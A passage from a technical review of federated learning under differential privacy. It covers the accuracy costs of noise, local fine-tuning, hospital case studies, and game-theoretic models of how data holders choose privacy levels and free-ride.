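| Clipping and noise | 16,931 (21.16%) | 11 of 100 |
| Median instead of average | 41,720 (52.15%) | 34 of 100 |

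The last row shows a defence against malicious participants, which did more damage than the noise. Differential privacy lowered average accuracy by 1.42 percentage points on words and 7.83 points on images. Although the drop on words was small, the number of users who were worse off more than doubled, because many had only a small advantage to begin with.

Yu and colleagues added very little noise. The server clipped each user's whole update to a length of 15, averaged 100 updates per round and added noise with σ = 0.01. They give no epsilon, but if σ is the standard deviation, as it usually is, the noise was only a fifteenth of the largest change one user could make to the average, far too little for a meaningful guarantee. With more noise the model didn't converge. Because the noise was so weak, some of the damage may come from clipping, which limits how much the model can learn from unusual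 users at any noise level.

Users whose own models already worked well had the least to gain. They often wrote short, repetitive posts unlike anyone else's, such as one that repeated the words "gucci gang". When Yu and colleagues retrained the unprotected model without the 7,377 users it had worked badly for, its average accuracy barely fell, from 20.02 to 20.01 percent. A project can therefore lose participants like these without much harm to the rest.

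### Adapting the joint model

Each user can repair much of the loss without anyone's cooperation by continuing to train the joint model on its own data. This local adaptation resembles the hospital's trick of combining noisy messages with its clean records. Yu and colleagues tried four versions:

- fine-tuning the whole model
- fine-tuning only its top layer
- multi-task learning, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the joint task
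- knowledge distillation, which keeps the adapted model's outputs close to the joint model's

Adaptation raised the private word model's average accuracy by 2.12 points, more than noise and clipping had lowered it. On images, it regained 6.83 of the 7.83 points lost. Of the 79,097 Reddit users whose data were suitable for adaptation, 1,465 (1.85 percent) still did worse than they would have by training alone. None of the image participants did. Without noise, 28 of the Reddit users would still have done worse.

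The figures seem to reflect whichever of the four methods worked best for each user, so a user who has to choose in advance would do somewhat worse. Even so, adaptation removes most of the accuracy argument against joining, at least for participants who can keep their adapted model to themselves.

### When training alone needs noise too

The comparison so far has assumed that a hospital training alone adds no noise. That is fair if the hospital uses its model only internally. But a hospital that publishes its model, or lets outsiders query it, has to protect its patients whether it trains alone or joins.

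*On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studies silos, meaning organisations with their own datasets, that each set their own record-level privacy guarantee and add noise during their own training. Since each silo's updates are already private, sharing them causes no further privacy loss. Joining then has an advantage over training alone, because averaging the updates cancels part of the noise.

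Their analysis of averages also allows the silos to differ. Suppose the true averages of the five hospitals' patient populations vary around a common value with a variance of 3, and each hospital wants to estimate its own. With the noise levels of the running example, the squared errors are:

| Epsilon | Training alone, with noise | Plain joint average | Best mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
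| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Without noise, the hospitals do better training alone than using the joint average, because their patients differ too much. At ε = 0.5, the joint average is more accurate. In general, it is more accurate once a hospital's own error, from sampling and noise together, exceeds the variance between the hospitals. A stronger privacy guarantee therefore gives these hospitals more reason to join.

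Liu and colleagues found the same reversal on real data from road sensors that classify passing vehicles. Training alone beat the joint model when neither used privacy, but lost to it under strong privacy guarantees. They recommend a method in which each silo trains its own model with a penalty for moving away from the average of all the models. A larger penalty means more collaboration, and the best penalty increases with the noise. On several datasets, this method clearly beat both training alone and the joint model over some range of epsilon.

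Two complications reduce the benefit. Fine-tuning works less well here than for the Reddit users, because the silo has to add noise to that step too and no longer has the others' updates to average it away. Choosing the penalty also requires trial runs on private data, which use up part of the privacy guarantee. In simulations with about ten trial values, the loss from these runs sometimes outweighed the advantage.

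### Predicting what a partner is worth

A bank would like to know before it signs a contract whether a collaboration is likely to help. Wu, Farokhi and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Collaboration in Convex Machine Learning with Differential Privacy*, derive a formula for this purpose. For smooth, strongly convex problems, the additional error that noise causes in the joint model is at most proportional to

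(1/n²) × (1/ε_1² + … + 1/ε_N²)

where n is now the total number of records. Doubling every epsilon or doubling every dataset cuts this error to a quarter. Before training starts, the parties need to know only the sizes of the datasets and the epsilons to compare possible partnerships.

Wu and colleagues tested the formula on two public datasets, each split among three imaginary banks. One contains about 890,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, used to predict interest rates. The other contains European card payments from September 2013, of which 0.172 percent were fraudulent. The error closely followed the predicted pattern on both. For loans, raising ε from 1 to 10 reduced the additional error about a hundredfold. The fraud model came within 90 percent of the noise-free model's quality at ε = 1 with 30,000 records per bank, while the loan model needed ε = 10 and 350,000 records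 per bank for a similar result.

The formula also shows when a partner does harm. If a bank with 100,000 records and ε = 1 trains with two partners that have 1,000 records and ε = 0.1 each, the partners add 2 percent more data, but the additional error is about 190 times what it would be if the bank trained alone at ε = 1. Wu and colleagues conclude that a project should exclude small datasets with strict privacy guarantees. A large dataset with a strict guarantee can still be worth including. If everyone uses the same epsilon, a newcomer reduces the error from noise only if it brings at least a little under half as many records as the average member.

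This result differs from the earlier one, in which additional noisy messages never hurt, because the two methods weight contributions differently. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, like standard federated learning, weights each bank's gradient by the bank's number of records, regardless of how noisy the gradient is. Tsoy and colleagues weight each message by its reliability, so a very noisy one does little damage. A project can therefore keep small, cautious data holders if it gives their updates less weight.

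The tests are a limited guide for real banks. The three banks held random-looking slices of one dataset, so their customers did not differ as real banks' customers would. The tests compare results with a joint model trained without noise, so they don't show how well a bank would do alone. Wu and colleagues also measured the error that training minimises, but with so few fraudulent payments, a model could have a low error and still miss many frauds.

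### Small groups lose more

Noise can also make the joint model's accuracy more unequal across patient groups. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients publishes a noisy average for each of two groups at ε = 1, using the values of the running example. Noise raises the squared error by about 12 percent for a group of 900 patients and by about 112 percent for a group of 100, just as it affects small hospitals more than large ones.

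Neural networks show a similar effect, partly because clipping shrinks the unusual gradients of rare cases. Yu and colleagues cite 2019 work that found differential privacy reduces accuracy more for under-represented participants. The review *Policy-Driven AI in Dataspaces* (2025) raises the same concern about smaller groups.

*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* treats five care units in one hospital database as separate data holders. The units had 466,351 admissions in total, and only about 2 percent of the patients died. Adding differential-privacy noise lowered the AUC only from 89.8 to 89.6 percent. With noise, the model flagged many more patients and caught 67 percent of the deaths instead of 44 percent, but the share of flagged patients who died fell from 22 to 14 percent.

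The same noise setting also gave the units unequal privacy guarantees. The emergency department, with 374,252 admissions, had ε = 1.19, while the general medicine unit, with 11,167, had a weaker guarantee of ε = 8.85. The general medicine unit also got the least accurate predictions of the four units the researchers could evaluate. Its AUC was 81 percent even without noise, compared with 90 percent for the emergency department.

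### What hospital studies find

Even without added noise, joint models have had mixed results against local ones in several hospital studies. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* uses five intensive-care databases to predict when patients can come off a ventilator. The joint model had an AUC of 74 percent, but three of the five databases did better alone, with 77, 79 and 80 percent. In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, which covers two centres, the joint model predicted long stays in intensive care as well as one centre's own model (90 percent) and slightly worse than the other's (87 compared with 89 percent). These holders gained no accuracy from joining even without noise, so they would need another reason to join, such as a model that works elsewhere. In the postoperative study, each centre's own model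 scored only 79 or 82 percent at the other centre.

Data holders whose own models are weak gain much more from joining than those whose models are strong. In *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, 11 Austrian hospitals' own models for predicting delirium had AUCs between 63.3 and 82.9 percent, compared with 85.5 percent for a model trained on the pooled data. Large hospitals' own models were generally better than those of small hospitals. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* also found that joint models beat local ones.

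In the blood-count collaboration that Zhang and colleagues simulated, 24 of the 25 centres did better with joint training than alone, and the centres with the weakest models improved most. Their method gave each centre a personalised version of the joint model, which probably helps explain why so few lost out. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical images, in which well-resourced sites mainly contributed and weaker sites mainly benefited. Ordinary local noise markedly reduced accuracy in that study, especially under strict privacy guarantees.

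Studies that add noise often leave out the local models. The table shows the AUC from three of these studies, with the ventilator study for comparison.

| Study | Holders | Training alone | Joint, no noise | Joint, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HIV-PrivFed* | 13 cities, 1,427 people | 56.5% on average | 62.8% | 62.9% (ε = 22), 55.3% (ε = 8) |
| *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* | 3 hospitals, 648 patients | not reported | 89.0% | 79.2% (ε = 10), 68.2% (ε = 5), 63.8% (ε = 1) |
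| *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* | 5 care units, 466,351 admissions | not reported | 89.8% | 89.6% (ε from 1.19 to 9.12) |
| *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* | 5 databases | 77 to 80% at three, below 74% at two | 74% | not tested |

Dataset size probably explains much of the difference between the sepsis and mortality studies, although they also added noise in different ways. The sepsis researchers estimated sensitivity from the size of each update instead of enforcing a limit by clipping, so their stated epsilons are not real privacy guarantees. Even so, their model at ε = 10 did worse than a simple combination of two standard classifiers, which reached 87.9 percent.

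For some holders, training alone is hardly an option. One of the three sepsis hospitals had only 24 patients in its training data, all of them with sepsis, so it could not have trained a model to tell sick from healthy patients. Kerkouche, Zunker and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* about German local health authorities, which often have too little data to train their own forecasting model. A joint model gave useful county forecasts even under holder-level privacy, though the epsilon it needed depended on the phase of the epidemic.

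*Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida, 2026) reports a much better result for a small group. Its joint model of heart disease, trained on five public datasets with 123 to 4,238 records each, reached an AUC of 96 percent under holder-level privacy at a stated ε of about 4.2. But that ε looks far too low. If all five holders take part in each of the 100 rounds, standard accounting for that noise setting gives an ε above 100 against the server and around 40 against someone who sees only the joint model. The study shows that a joint model can tolerate some noise, but not that five small hospitals can get both a strong guarantee and a better model than they would get alone.

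The exact shares that Yu and colleagues measured in 2020 shouldn't be applied to today's projects. They trained small networks from scratch, whereas many projects now train only a small part of a pretrained model. In *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, whose method hides the participation of 96 silos, networks trained from scratch did no better than chance. Adapting a small top layer of a pretrained model kept 85 percent of the noise-free accuracy on images and 81 percent on text.

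Pretraining also helps a holder that stays out, which can adapt the same model on its own data without noise. The break-even level may therefore have fallen less than the accuracy figures suggest. The newer hospital studies still fit the general pattern that Yu and colleagues described, in which holders with good models of their own gain little or nothing from joining, even before anyone adds noise, and those with weak models gain the most.

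## What privacy level would a self-interested holder choose?

Suppose each hospital could set its own epsilon instead of accepting the server's. A self-interested hospital would add noise until a little more protection was no longer worth the resulting loss of accuracy.

### A holder's best epsilon

In the simplest case, a little algebra on the formulas of Tsoy and colleagues gives that point. This is an illustration rather than a published finding, because the server sets the noise in their analysis.

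The hospital's only reward is the plain average of the N noisy messages. As before, noise with a standard deviation of a gives ε = k/a, where k ≈ 0.87 for 100 records. The hospital's utility is −ε² − l × E, where l is the weight it places on accuracy and E is the squared error.

The hospital's own noise affects both parts of its utility. The privacy cost, ε², equals k²/a², so more noise lowers it. But more noise also raises the error. Averaging divides each message by N, so noise with variance a² adds a²/N² to E. The part of the total cost that the hospital controls is therefore

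k²/a² + l × a²/N²

Multiplying these two terms always gives k²l/N², however large the noise. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting the terms equal gives the best noise variance and the best epsilon:

a² = k × N / √l

ε = √(k × √l / N)

For five hospitals with 100 records each, the formulas give these choices:

| Accuracy weight | Best noise variance | Chosen epsilon | Squared error if all five choose it | Utility from joining | Utility from training alone |
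|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.42 | 1.07 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.62 | 0.59 | −3.3 | −5.0 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.39 | −8.7 | −20 |

The more a hospital values accuracy, the weaker the privacy guarantee it chooses, but the effect is gradual. Its chosen ε grows with the fourth root of the weight it puts on accuracy, so that weight must increase 16-fold for ε to double. The hospital chooses ε = 1 at a weight of about 33.

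A hospital with a weight of 1 would choose ε = 0.42, but if all five did so, the joint average would be less accurate than each hospital's own average, so they would rather train alone. If the hospitals are identical, joining is worthwhile only above a weight of about 1.7, and a hospital at that threshold chooses ε ≈ 0.48. Because the most cautious hospitals never join, the epsilons chosen within a project understate how much holders in general care about privacy.

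Hospitals choose stronger privacy guarantees when groups or datasets are larger. In a group of fifty, a hospital's own noise has much less effect on the average, so a hospital with a weight of 5 chooses ε ≈ 0.20 instead of 0.62. With 10,000 records per hospital instead of 100, a member of the group of five would choose ε ≈ 0.07.

The illustration assumes that the hospital must use the plain average. If it could instead combine the other hospitals' messages with its own clean records, its noise would not affect its own estimate. It would then have no accuracy reason to limit the noise and could free-ride, benefiting from accuracy that other hospitals give up privacy to provide.

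### When the choice depends on the others

In a plain average, every message's noise adds to the error separately, so a hospital's best epsilon is the same whatever the others do. That changes if the average gives noisier messages less weight. Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau (2015) analyse that case in *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects*. In their model, each person holds one private number and decides how much noise to add before an analyst averages the numbers.

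Their model has no epsilon. People choose a precision, which is one divided by the variance of the noisy number, and the squared error of the average is one divided by the sum of all the precisions. In the version they solve completely, a person with precision p pays a privacy cost of c × p^m, where m is at least 2, plus the squared error. If everyone has the same costs, the only equilibrium is

p = (1 / (c × m × N²))^(1/(m+1))

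unless this is higher than the precision of a number without noise, in which case people add none.

When c = 1 and m = 2, each person in a group of five chooses a precision of 0.27, compared with 0.058 in a group of fifty. The error of the average falls only from 0.74 to 0.34 as the group grows from five to fifty. Without noise, it would fall to a tenth.

In this model, it can't be an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because the error with no data would be infinite and any one person would gain by sending something. This assumes that people have no estimate of their own to fall back on, so it need not hold for a company that can train its own model.

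### The collaborative learning game

Pejó, Tang and Biczók (2019), in *Together or Alone*, study two holders that could each train alone. Each chooses how strongly to protect its data, on a scale from p = 0 (no protection) to p = 1 (complete protection). For differential privacy they set p = 1/(1 + ε), so ε = 4 corresponds to 0.2 and ε = 1 to 0.5. A holder's utility is

u = B × gain − C × c(p)

The gain is how much the joint model lowers the holder's error compared with training alone, or zero if the joint model is no better. The privacy loss c(p) falls from 1 with no protection to 0 with complete protection. B and C are the weights on accuracy and privacy. Only the ratio C/B affects the choice. A higher ratio means the holder cares more about privacy, so it works in the opposite direction to l. Pejó and colleagues call a holder with C = 0 unconcerned and any other holder concerned. Both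 holders know each other's weights.

Training alone is always an equilibrium. If the partner sends only noise, the joint model can't be more accurate than the holder's own, so the holder would give up privacy for nothing by sharing. Neither side gains by sharing first, even when both would gain by sharing together.

Whether the holders can also settle on collaboration depends on how concerned they are about privacy. An unconcerned holder adds no noise. A concerned holder with an unconcerned partner raises its protection until the weighted accuracy loss from a little more protection would equal the weighted privacy gain. If its utility at that point is negative, it trains alone.

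For two privacy-concerned holders, Pejó and colleagues prove that another equilibrium exists if each holder's error responds to its own protection in the same way. A single function of both choices then rises whenever either holder improves its own utility. This function can't rise forever, so the improvements must eventually stop, at an equilibrium. The proof doesn't guarantee that both holders are better off at this equilibrium than training alone, and a holder that isn't would leave.

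The price of privacy measures how much accuracy the holders give up at an equilibrium:

price of privacy = 1 − (total gain at the equilibrium) / (total gain with no protection)

It is 0 if nobody protects anything and 1 if the holders train alone.

### What two film-rating companies would choose

To quantify the game, Pejó and colleagues simulated two companies that recommend films. They used about a million ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users and ten million ratings by 46,462 Netflix users, and divided the users at random between the companies. The model describes each user and each film by four numbers and predicts a rating from them. Each company kept its users' numbers to itself, and the two passed the film numbers back and forth during training.

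To protect its data, a company added noise to the ratings before training. The privacy guarantee covers the value of a single rating, which is much weaker than a guarantee covering a whole person. The average MovieLens user in the data has 165 ratings, so ε = 4 per rating adds up to about 660 across all of that user's ratings.

Without noise, both companies did better together than alone, and the one with less data gained more. It could therefore use a stronger privacy guarantee than its partner and still do better than it would alone.

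A company's accuracy depended more on its own noise than on its partner's. In one company's estimates for the Netflix data, where 0 is the accuracy of training alone, collaborating without noise gained it 0.28. The gain fell to 0.24 if only the partner used ε = 1.5, but became a loss of 0.07 if only the company itself did. This is probably because a company learned its own users' tastes from its own noisy ratings, while the partner's noise reached it only through the film numbers. A company might lose less if it learned its users' tastes from a clean copy of its ratings.

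When the partner was unconcerned about privacy, the other company's choice on the MovieLens data depended on its privacy-to-accuracy ratio as follows:

| Privacy-to-accuracy ratio | Chosen protection | Price of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.35 | none | 0% |
| 0.35 to 1.15 | ε = 4 | 6.6% |
| Above 1.15 | trains alone | 100% |

The company gained 0.99 from collaboration without noise and about 0.92 at ε = 4, while its privacy loss fell from 1 to 0.8. Adding noise at this level therefore lowers the accuracy gain by 0.07 and the privacy loss by 0.2, which is worthwhile once the ratio exceeds 0.35 (0.07/0.2). Joining at ε = 4 stops being worthwhile at a ratio of 1.15 (0.92/0.8).

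Pejó and colleagues also let the companies delete some of their ratings instead of adding noise. Partial deletion was never worthwhile. A company whose partner was unconcerned about privacy shared all its ratings up to a ratio of 0.99 and none above it.

With two concerned companies, the calculation started from no protection and let them adjust to each other in turn until neither wanted to change:

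| | Second company's ratio 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First company's ratio 0 to 0.3** | No protection (0% lost) | Only the second uses ε = 4 (6.6% lost) | Both train alone |
| **0.4 to 0.9** | Only the first uses ε = 4 (6.6% lost) | Both use ε = 4 (13.1% lost) | Both train alone |
| **1 or more** | Both train alone | Both train alone | Both train alone |

When the companies collaborate, they use a weak privacy guarantee or none, and a company that wants a strong one stays out. Pejó and colleagues conclude that collaboration is practical only if one side is unconcerned about privacy, or if both have similar amounts of data and put fairly little weight on privacy.

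Part of this pattern comes from how the calculation was set up. It uses accuracy measured at a few protection levels and joins the points with straight lines, which makes the best choice jump from one point to the next. Since ε = 4 is one of those points, the true optimum could be somewhat higher or lower. The privacy loss, ε/(1 + ε), also levels off. It reaches 80 percent of its maximum at ε = 4, so a company at that level loses only a little more by dropping protection altogether. Starting the calculation from stronger protection widened the range of ratios over which both companies ended up training alone.

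### Many holders at once

With hundreds of holders, working out how each responds to every other becomes impractical. A mean-field game instead has each holder respond only to the average choice, an approximation that becomes exact as the number of holders grows without limit. *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning* (Zhao and Chen, 2026) applies this method to joint training.

Each holder in their model picks a noise strength from a short list (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 or 2) to minimise

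training loss + β × δ

The preference β measures how much the holder cares about privacy, and δ is the failure allowance, which in this model shrinks as the noise grows. Zhao and Chen write the noise strength as ε, so a larger ε means more noise, whereas a larger privacy level means less. They prove that an equilibrium exists, meaning that for some average choice, the holders' best responses to it have that same average.

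They tested the game on simulated groups of five, eight and ten holders, with preferences spaced evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. The table compares the results on two of the tasks with those of DP-SGD.

| Task | Guessing | Mean-field game | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting artificial data into two classes (8 holders) | about 50% | 46.0% (δ = 0.47) | 50.0% (ε = 14.2, δ = 0.00001) |
| Recognising handwritten digits (10 holders) | about 10% | 9.4% (δ = 1.0) | 12.0% (ε = 23.7, δ = 0.00001) |

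None of these models learned anything useful. The mean-field game's guarantees are empty too, since a δ of 0.47 would allow a procedure to expose a record outright almost half the time, and a δ of 1 rules out nothing. In theory, the guarantee gets stronger with every training round, but only if the noise strength exceeds a threshold, which is about 1.01 with the experiments' settings and gradients at the clipping limit. At the equilibrium Zhao and Chen report, holders mostly choose a noise strength of 0.3 or 0.5.

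The study also leaves open how concern about privacy changes a holder's choice. According to the main text and a figure, the noise strength falls as β rises, so more cautious holders would add less noise. Zhao and Chen's formula in an appendix gives the opposite result. Their algorithm's rule also divides the training loss by the noise strength plus a small constant, so for a given loss, more noise lowers both parts of the cost and nothing limits the noise. The study offers a way to calculate equilibria for large groups, but no usable evidence about the privacy levels those groups would choose.

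### Nobody has measured the cost of privacy

All these models make an assumption about how much privacy matters to a holder. Pejó and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and they list finding realistic weights among the problems to solve before anyone can use the game in practice. *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (Hong and Duan, 2023) gives each holder a privacy sensitivity between 0 and 1 and assumes the holder's privacy cost grows in proportion to epsilon.

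In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025) criticise an earlier pricing scheme for setting holders' costs subjectively. But they also chose the value of the model and the cost of privacy by hand in their own simulation, where holders earn tokens for adding less noise. Above ε = 1, the privacy cost grows with the cube of ε − 1. Holders stay for all the training rounds at ε = 15 but leave before the end at ε = 17. These results depend only on the chosen functions, because the utility calculation doesn't use the training data.

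The shape of the cost function matters a lot when privacy is weak. The next table repeats the five-hospital illustration with four cost functions that all equal 1 at ε = 1 and differ only in how the cost grows on either side. The noise formula is only a rough guide above ε = 1.

| Privacy cost | Chosen epsilon, accuracy weight 5 | Weight 20 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε³ | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
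| ε² | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| ε | 0.67 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2ε/(1 + ε), which levels off | 0.78 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

At a weight of 5, the cost function hardly affects the holder's choice. At a weight of 100, the choice ranges from a moderate guarantee to a weak one, and the highest epsilon comes from the type of function that Pejó and colleagues used. Under all four functions, a holder who values accuracy more accepts a weaker guarantee, but how weak depends on the function. Some weight would also fit almost any epsilon that a holder might choose, so a single observed privacy level can't confirm or refute the theory.

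A real cost function might also contain a step. A hospital whose lawyers approve ε = 2 and reject anything above it would choose 2 across a wide range of accuracy weights, and a better joint model would not lead it to choose a higher ε. Chessa and colleagues find a related effect in their model, where people's precision depends less on how many others take part as the privacy cost comes closer to a step.

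Epsilon may also be a poor measure of harm, because it limits what an attacker could learn, whether or not anyone attacks. *A Game-theoretic Framework for Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) includes the attacker as a player. The server tries to reconstruct the holders' data, and each round of the attack reduces its payoff. If it doesn't attack, the holders lose no privacy, so a holder that knew an attack wouldn't be worthwhile for the server could safely add less noise. But the players don't know their own payoffs exactly, since accuracy and leakage both depend partly on chance. The framework therefore assumes an oracle, which real data holders don't have, that gives each player the upper and lower limits of its payoffs.

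### Estimating accuracy without the joint data

Even a holder that knew its own weights would need to know how accurate the joint model would be at each combination of privacy levels. Measuring this directly requires the joint data, which the holders are trying not to share. Pejó and colleagues suggest a workaround they call self-division. A holder splits its own data into two halves, treats them as two partners, and trains a joint model on them at several noise levels. It then uses the results to estimate the accuracy of the real collaboration.

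Self-division can work only if the partner's data resemble the holder's own, so a hospital whose patients differ from its partner's would get misleading estimates. The halves are also smaller than the real datasets, so noise does more damage to them. In experiments with datasets of different sizes, Pejó and colleagues found that the estimates were best when the number of ratings each company held, multiplied by the share of possible user-film pairs that had a rating, was about 100,000. This rule comes from the same two collections of film ratings, so it may not apply to other kinds of data.

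In a test of the method on Netflix data, two companies both had a privacy-to-accuracy ratio of 0.1. Using halves of its own data, each company concluded that neither should use any protection. The estimated utilities were 0.18 for the first company and 0.07 for the second, close to the 0.21 and 0.07 they would actually have received with those choices. But the real equilibrium was for both to use ε = 4, with a price of privacy of 25 percent. The mistake was easy to make because, in each company's estimates, using no protection beat ε = 4 by only about 0.01.

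Both companies did better by following the wrong advice than they would have at the real equilibrium, where they would have received only 0.14 and 0.06. However, at least one of them could then have gained by adding noise.

The same ratio of 0.1 had led to no protection on the MovieLens data. Collaboration raised accuracy much less on the Netflix data, so a holder had less to lose by adding noise. A holder's privacy level therefore depends on more than its preferences, and the same company could reasonably choose a weak guarantee with one partner and a stronger one with another.

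## Can holders add too much noise instead?

A hospital that sets its own noise considers only its own loss of accuracy, but its noise also makes the joint model worse for the other members. It therefore adds more noise, and gets a stronger privacy guarantee, than the group as a whole would choose. The size of this effect depends on how much a holder's own noise affects the model it gets back.

### One hospital's choice and the group's

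Suppose again that five hospitals with 100 records each have an accuracy weight of 5 and receive only the plain average of their noisy messages. A hospital choosing alone adds noise with a variance of

a² = k × N / √l

where l is the accuracy weight. It chooses this much because its own noise adds only a²/N² to the error of the average. If the hospitals instead agree on one noise level, everyone's noise changes together and adds a²/N. Each hospital's cost from privacy and noise is then

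k²/a² + l × a²/N

which is smallest at

a² = k × √N / √l

When N holders each choose their own noise selfishly, the variance is √N times the group's best, and ε is smaller by a factor of the fourth root of N. Five hospitals choosing alone pick ε ≈ 0.62 and get a squared error of 0.59. If they chose together, they would pick ε ≈ 0.93 and get an error of 0.37, and all five would be better off.

However, the agreement would not hold by itself. If four hospitals keep to ε = 0.93 and the fifth goes back to 0.62, the fifth gains 0.27 in utility and each of the others loses 0.21.

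The gap widens as the group grows:

| Hospitals | Epsilon, each choosing alone | Squared error | Epsilon by agreement | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.075 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.019 |

When each hospital chooses its noise level alone, the error is 1/N + k/√l. The first term shrinks as hospitals join, but the second doesn't, because each hospital adds more noise as the group grows, so the error never falls below about 0.39. If the hospitals agree on a noise level together, the error falls toward zero. The formula that Tsoy and colleagues derive for gradient-based training has the same pattern, and the best common noise variance in it grows with √N.

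Excess noise also keeps out hospitals that could have benefited. If each hospital sets its own noise level, joining a group of five is worthwhile only above an accuracy weight of about 1.7. If the group agrees on noise levels, the threshold drops to 0.94. For a group of fifty, the thresholds are 0.82 and 0.06 respectively.

Pejó and colleagues describe a 2016 model with a similar outcome. A learner announces a privacy level, and the data holders then add whatever noise they like. At equilibrium, each holder chooses its noise independently of the others, and the loss of accuracy is high.

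### When a holder's own noise costs it nothing

The incentive to add noise is much stronger if each hospital can combine the others' messages with its own clean records. Its own noise then doesn't affect its estimate, only the privacy part of its utility, −ε², which is highest at ε = 0. Each hospital therefore does best by sending nothing useful, whatever the others do, so in the only equilibrium every hospital trains alone.

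In the example, each hospital has a utility of −5 if it trains alone. If all five used ε ≈ 0.79, each would have a utility of −2.4 and an error of 0.36. But a hospital that secretly sent pure noise would avoid losing 0.63 in utility from reduced privacy and keep the same accuracy, while the error of the other four would rise to 0.42. Tsoy and colleagues' mutually beneficial protocols therefore work only if the server can enforce each hospital's noise level.

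Which pull a holder feels thus depends on the arrangement:

- If all holders use one shared model, each bears a share of the damage from its own noise. It protects its data too strongly from the group's point of view, but it still contributes.
- If a holder can combine the others' contributions with its own clean data, it bears none of the damage and has no reason to contribute.
- If a holder's own noise hurts it more than anyone else, it has a strong reason to choose a weak guarantee. The two film-rating companies were in this position, since each learned its users' tastes from its own noisy ratings.

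Federated learning normally belongs to the first type, because every holder receives the same joint model. A holder that fine-tunes this model on clean records probably moves partway toward the second type, because fine-tuning can restore some of what the holder's own noise removed.

### Accuracy as a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it. People left to themselves usually contribute too little to public goods, and the same reasoning applies to an estimate that anyone can use.

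*Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013) applies this idea to privacy noise. In its model, an analyst knows some public facts about each person, such as age, and wants to learn how these relate to a private value, such as a test result. Each person adds noise to the private value and reports the result along with the noise's variance. The analyst fits a linear model that gives noisier reports less weight. Each person has a privacy cost, which rises with the precision of their own report, and an estimation cost, which is the same for everyone and falls as the model improves.

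The game has exactly one equilibrium with a usable model. If the model has two or more coefficients, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. One person's data can't determine two coefficients, so nobody gains by contributing alone. The analyst can rule out such outcomes by capping the noise or by recruiting enough people who will contribute regardless.

Even the usable equilibrium has a higher total cost than necessary. Ioannidis and Loiseau measure this with the price of stability, the total cost at the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. This ratio can't exceed the number of people, n. If the privacy cost is proportional to precision raised to the power m, and the estimation cost is the summed variance of the coefficients, the ratio is at most n^(1/(m+1)). For 100 people, that limit is 10 when the privacy cost is linear and about 4.6 when it is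 quadratic. In the hospital example, the total cost when each hospital acts selfishly is 1.2 times the minimum for five hospitals and 3.2 times for fifty.

Ioannidis and Loiseau prove that the standard way of weighting the reports gives the most accurate model, even after everyone has adjusted their noise to the weighting. The proof compares methods under the same estimation cost, and covers only unbiased linear methods whose departure from the standard weighting doesn't depend on people's noise.

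These results assume that everyone benefits equally from a better model. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* (2021) keeps this assumption in a later version of the game, and its proofs depend on it. The assumption suits medical findings that any doctor can use, but is less suitable for a consortium in which each hospital judges the joint model on its own patients.

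### Refusing very noisy data

An analyst could set a minimum precision and refuse any data noisier than that. Chessa and colleagues study this rule for a single average, where each person either sends a number at a precision they choose or sends nothing.

The rule works because it changes the decision people face. Someone who can choose freely asks whether slightly more precision is worth slightly less privacy. Someone facing a minimum has to compare meeting it with dropping out, which would deprive the estimate of their whole contribution. With N people at precision p, dropping out raises the squared error from 1/(Np) to 1/((N − 1)p), a difference of 1/(N(N − 1)p). People accept the minimum as long as their privacy cost, c × p^m, is no larger than this difference. The highest minimum that keeps everyone in is therefore

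p = (1 / (c × N × (N − 1)))^(1/(m+1))

The table shows the squared error of the average for c = 1 and m = 2. The last column is the error at the precision that would minimise everyone's total cost.

| People | Each chooses freely | Highest minimum that everyone accepts | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Chessa and colleagues estimate the improvement in large groups at 25 to 30 percent for m between about 2 and 10, and their simulations show 20 to 40 percent. That is useful for a rule that costs nothing, but in the group of fifty it closes less than a third of the gap.

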